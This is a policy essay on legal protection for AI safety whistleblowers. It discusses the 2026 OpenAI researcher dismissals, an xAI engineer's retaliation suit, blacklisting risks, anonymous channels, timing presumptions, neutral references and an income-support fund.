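OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not publish details of the violations.

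The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, posted online on 8 October. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three researchers also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly.

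More details emerged at the end of October. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

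The use of disappearing messages is ambiguous evidence, because someone might want them either to leak secrets or to keep an employer from reading an innocent conversation. If the chats contained only general opinions about safety, the researchers may have lost their best proof of that. OpenAI may also be unable to prove that the chats contained secrets.

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what its staff share. Details of a recent security failure could help attackers, and a company can't run an investigation if employees pass on whatever they like. It would matter whether OpenAI applied its rules evenly. Its explanation would look weaker if other employees had used disappearing messages with outside researchers and kept their jobs, and stronger if it had fired people for the same conduct when safety was not involved.

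Even if their account is correct, the three have an uncertain claim under current law. METR and Redwood Research are not among the recipients named in SB 53 and section 1102.5. Korbak could argue that METR was acting as part of OpenAI's own investigation, but a court would have to stretch the wording to agree. The sample carve-out would protect warning an outside evaluator but not handing over trade secrets, so the parties would still have to argue about what the messages contained.

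On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise that the company would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information. A letter from members of the minority party can draw attention to a dispute, but it cannot force a company to answer or to reinstate anyone.

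According to the same letter, months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The letter does not accuse OpenAI of punishing the two employees, but their experience helps explain why a worker might talk to an outside evaluator after raising concerns with her managers.

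In November California sued OpenAI over the breach. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. The case relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, not retaliation law, so winning it would not compensate the researchers. But if a court agrees that such conduct is unlawful, section 1102.5 will more clearly protect employees who later report it to the state. As of early December 2026, neither the three researchers nor the executive dismissed in January appears to have filed a retaliation lawsuit.

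### A retaliation claim against xAI

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who worked on the chatbot Grok, sued in California on 9 June 2026. Dunya News' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) reports his claim that trying to put guardrails on Grok made him a target for the company's leaders. His concerns included safety and discriminatory bias, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

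凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, adds that Kim left in September 2025 and particularly feared that Grok would spread information about weapons of mass destruction. The suit alleges possible violations of laws on consumer protection, unfair business practices, internet regulation, and weapons and explosives. xAI and SpaceX had not commented when the report appeared.

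The list of laws is probably long because section 1102.5 requires a suspected violation. Kim's lawyers have to connect the danger to something a legislature had already prohibited, and then connect his warnings to his dismissal.

### Are AI companies blacklisting critics?

No court or agency appears to have publicly found that AI companies blacklisted a worker for giving a safety warning. The 2026 dismissals are evidence about what happens inside a company, but they don't show that other companies refused to hire the people involved. Workers may still reasonably fear blacklisting. Private warnings between employers are hard to detect, so the absence of proven cases is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

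The small number of leading AI companies makes blacklisting easier. If only five employers can offer a researcher work on the most advanced models and two of them avoid her, she loses 40% of her options, compared with 4% if there were fifty similar employers. Senior people at a few companies are also likely to know each other, so one conversation can reach a large part of the market.

Technology companies have coordinated their hiring before. In 2010 the US Justice Department accused Apple, Google, Intel and others of agreeing not to recruit one another's employees. Four companies later settled a lawsuit by the workers for $415 million. The no-recruitment agreements were meant to keep valued staff, not to punish critics, but they show that competitors can cooperate on hiring even when engineers are scarce. The workers could prove the arrangement partly because executives had put it in emails.

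Demand for talent works against a blacklist. If five companies secretly agree not to hire an excellent researcher, any one of them could hire her without having to outbid the others, so each has a reason to break the agreement. But each company might instead decide on its own that someone who criticised her last employer will criticise the next one, and in that case competition does little to help her.

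A company that fears losing secrets could reasonably reject an applicant who had copied thousands of confidential files. It has less reason to reject one who took no documents but publicly said that a model had failed a safety test. A recruiter with a hundred applications may never look into the difference, especially if the applicant's former employer has publicly accused her of mishandling information. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported OpenAI's accusation against the three researchers before they had published their letter. Any employer that followed the news would have seen it without a private phone call.

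Some critics do find other work in the field. Kim now heads a think tank on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), and Daniel Kokotajlo went on to lead an AI forecasting nonprofit. But they are among the best-known critics, so their careers are weak evidence of what would happen to a junior engineer unknown to donors. A think tank also can't usually offer the pay of a leading AI company or access to unreleased models, so even a critic who finds a good job in AI safety may no longer be among the first to see dangers.

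Researchers could measure this better by following the careers of people who signed open letters and comparing them with similar colleagues who did not. They could also send employers matched applications, some of which mention a past safety warning. The question is worth testing because women's hiring at startups fell after the NDA laws, which suggests that employers may avoid people who seem likely to speak. However, an experiment on five companies would produce very few observations.

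### Anonymous channels

People avoid retaliation most reliably when their employer never learns who spoke. Most of the organisations GAO interviewed thought accessible and confidential channels encourage people to report. Specialists at two of them wanted channels that management could not track, because many employers can monitor their staff's communications. Another specialist had seen companies put a known retaliator in charge of receiving reports.

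Reporting to a government agency avoids some of these problems. The SEC accepts anonymous reports through a lawyer and does not name recipients when it announces rewards, but it warns that it may have to reveal a person's identity in legal proceedings. An agency that received AI warnings could use the same system, with technical staff to send the lawyer follow-up questions.

Anonymity protects a worker less when only a dozen people saw a failed test, and less still if only two of them had objected to it in a meeting. Rules that require workers to complain internally before going to officials therefore make the official report easier to trace. A carve-out should let workers go straight to an agency.

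Anonymity also makes a later retaliation claim harder, since the worker must show that the company knew or suspected she had made the report. OSHA does not accept anonymous retaliation complaints, because it has to examine what happened to a particular person. She could make her claim easier to prove by leaving a dated copy of her report with her lawyer, which would show what she reported and when.

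### Presumptions based on timing

Because the employer holds most of the evidence, a law can presume retaliation when punishment soon follows a report. California has done this since 2024 for certain protected complaints. An employer that punishes a worker within 90 days of the complaint must give a lawful reason.

Suppose a company dismisses 10% of its staff each year for ordinary reasons. Out of 200 people who report a danger, about five would lose their jobs within 90 days of reporting anyway. If the company also fires 15 people in retaliation, a presumption of retaliation would be right in 15 of 20 cases. If it fires only one in retaliation, the presumption would be wrong in five of six cases. The employer therefore needs a fair chance to explain the dismissal.

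A presumption that disappears as soon as the employer offers an explanation gives employees little protection, because almost every employer will have an explanation. Section 1102.5 is stronger at the next stage. It uses the same two-step test as Sarbanes-Oxley, and the employer must prove its defense by clear and convincing evidence. An AI law could combine that standard with the timing rule.

The presumption should last longer than 90 days for AI workers. A company could easily wait until day 91, or until the next annual review or share sale, to retaliate. A one-year period would cover most such delays, though it would also protect more people whose dismissal had nothing to do with their warning. A presumption based on timing will not help much against a rival company, which may reject a worker years later without knowing when she reported.

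### Neutral references and income support

A neutral reference confirms only the worker's job title and dates of employment. According to GAO, some of the laws OSHA enforces let it order an employer that has retaliated to provide one. Workers can also ask for one in a settlement, and the employer gives up almost nothing by agreeing. A neutral reference would help someone who reported a danger confidentially much more than it would help Korbak, Wang or Balesni, whose dispute any recruiter can find online.

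A neutral reference may also look suspicious if other applicants have glowing ones. Companies could avoid this by giving every former employee the same basic reference. But that would stop them from warning the next employer about a harasser, recreating the secrecy the harassment laws were meant to end. A better rule would guarantee neutral references only to people who made protected warnings, and leave employers free to disclose proven harassment or violence.

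Income support could help sooner than any of these. Paying a dismissed researcher half of a $300,000 salary for six months would cost $75,000, so a $10 million fund could support about 133 people. The fund could decide each case from the researcher's written warning and dismissal date, without waiting for a court to find retaliation, and ask for repayment if she later won damages. It could also support people who resigned so they could speak, as Kokotajlo did.

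Such a fund would sometimes pay people whom the company had good reason to dismiss. That mistake may be acceptable, since the company would not have to take them back and would not be declared guilty of anything. Six months of support would cover an ordinary job search, but it would replace little of the $1.5 million that the researcher would lose if the whole industry refused to hire her.
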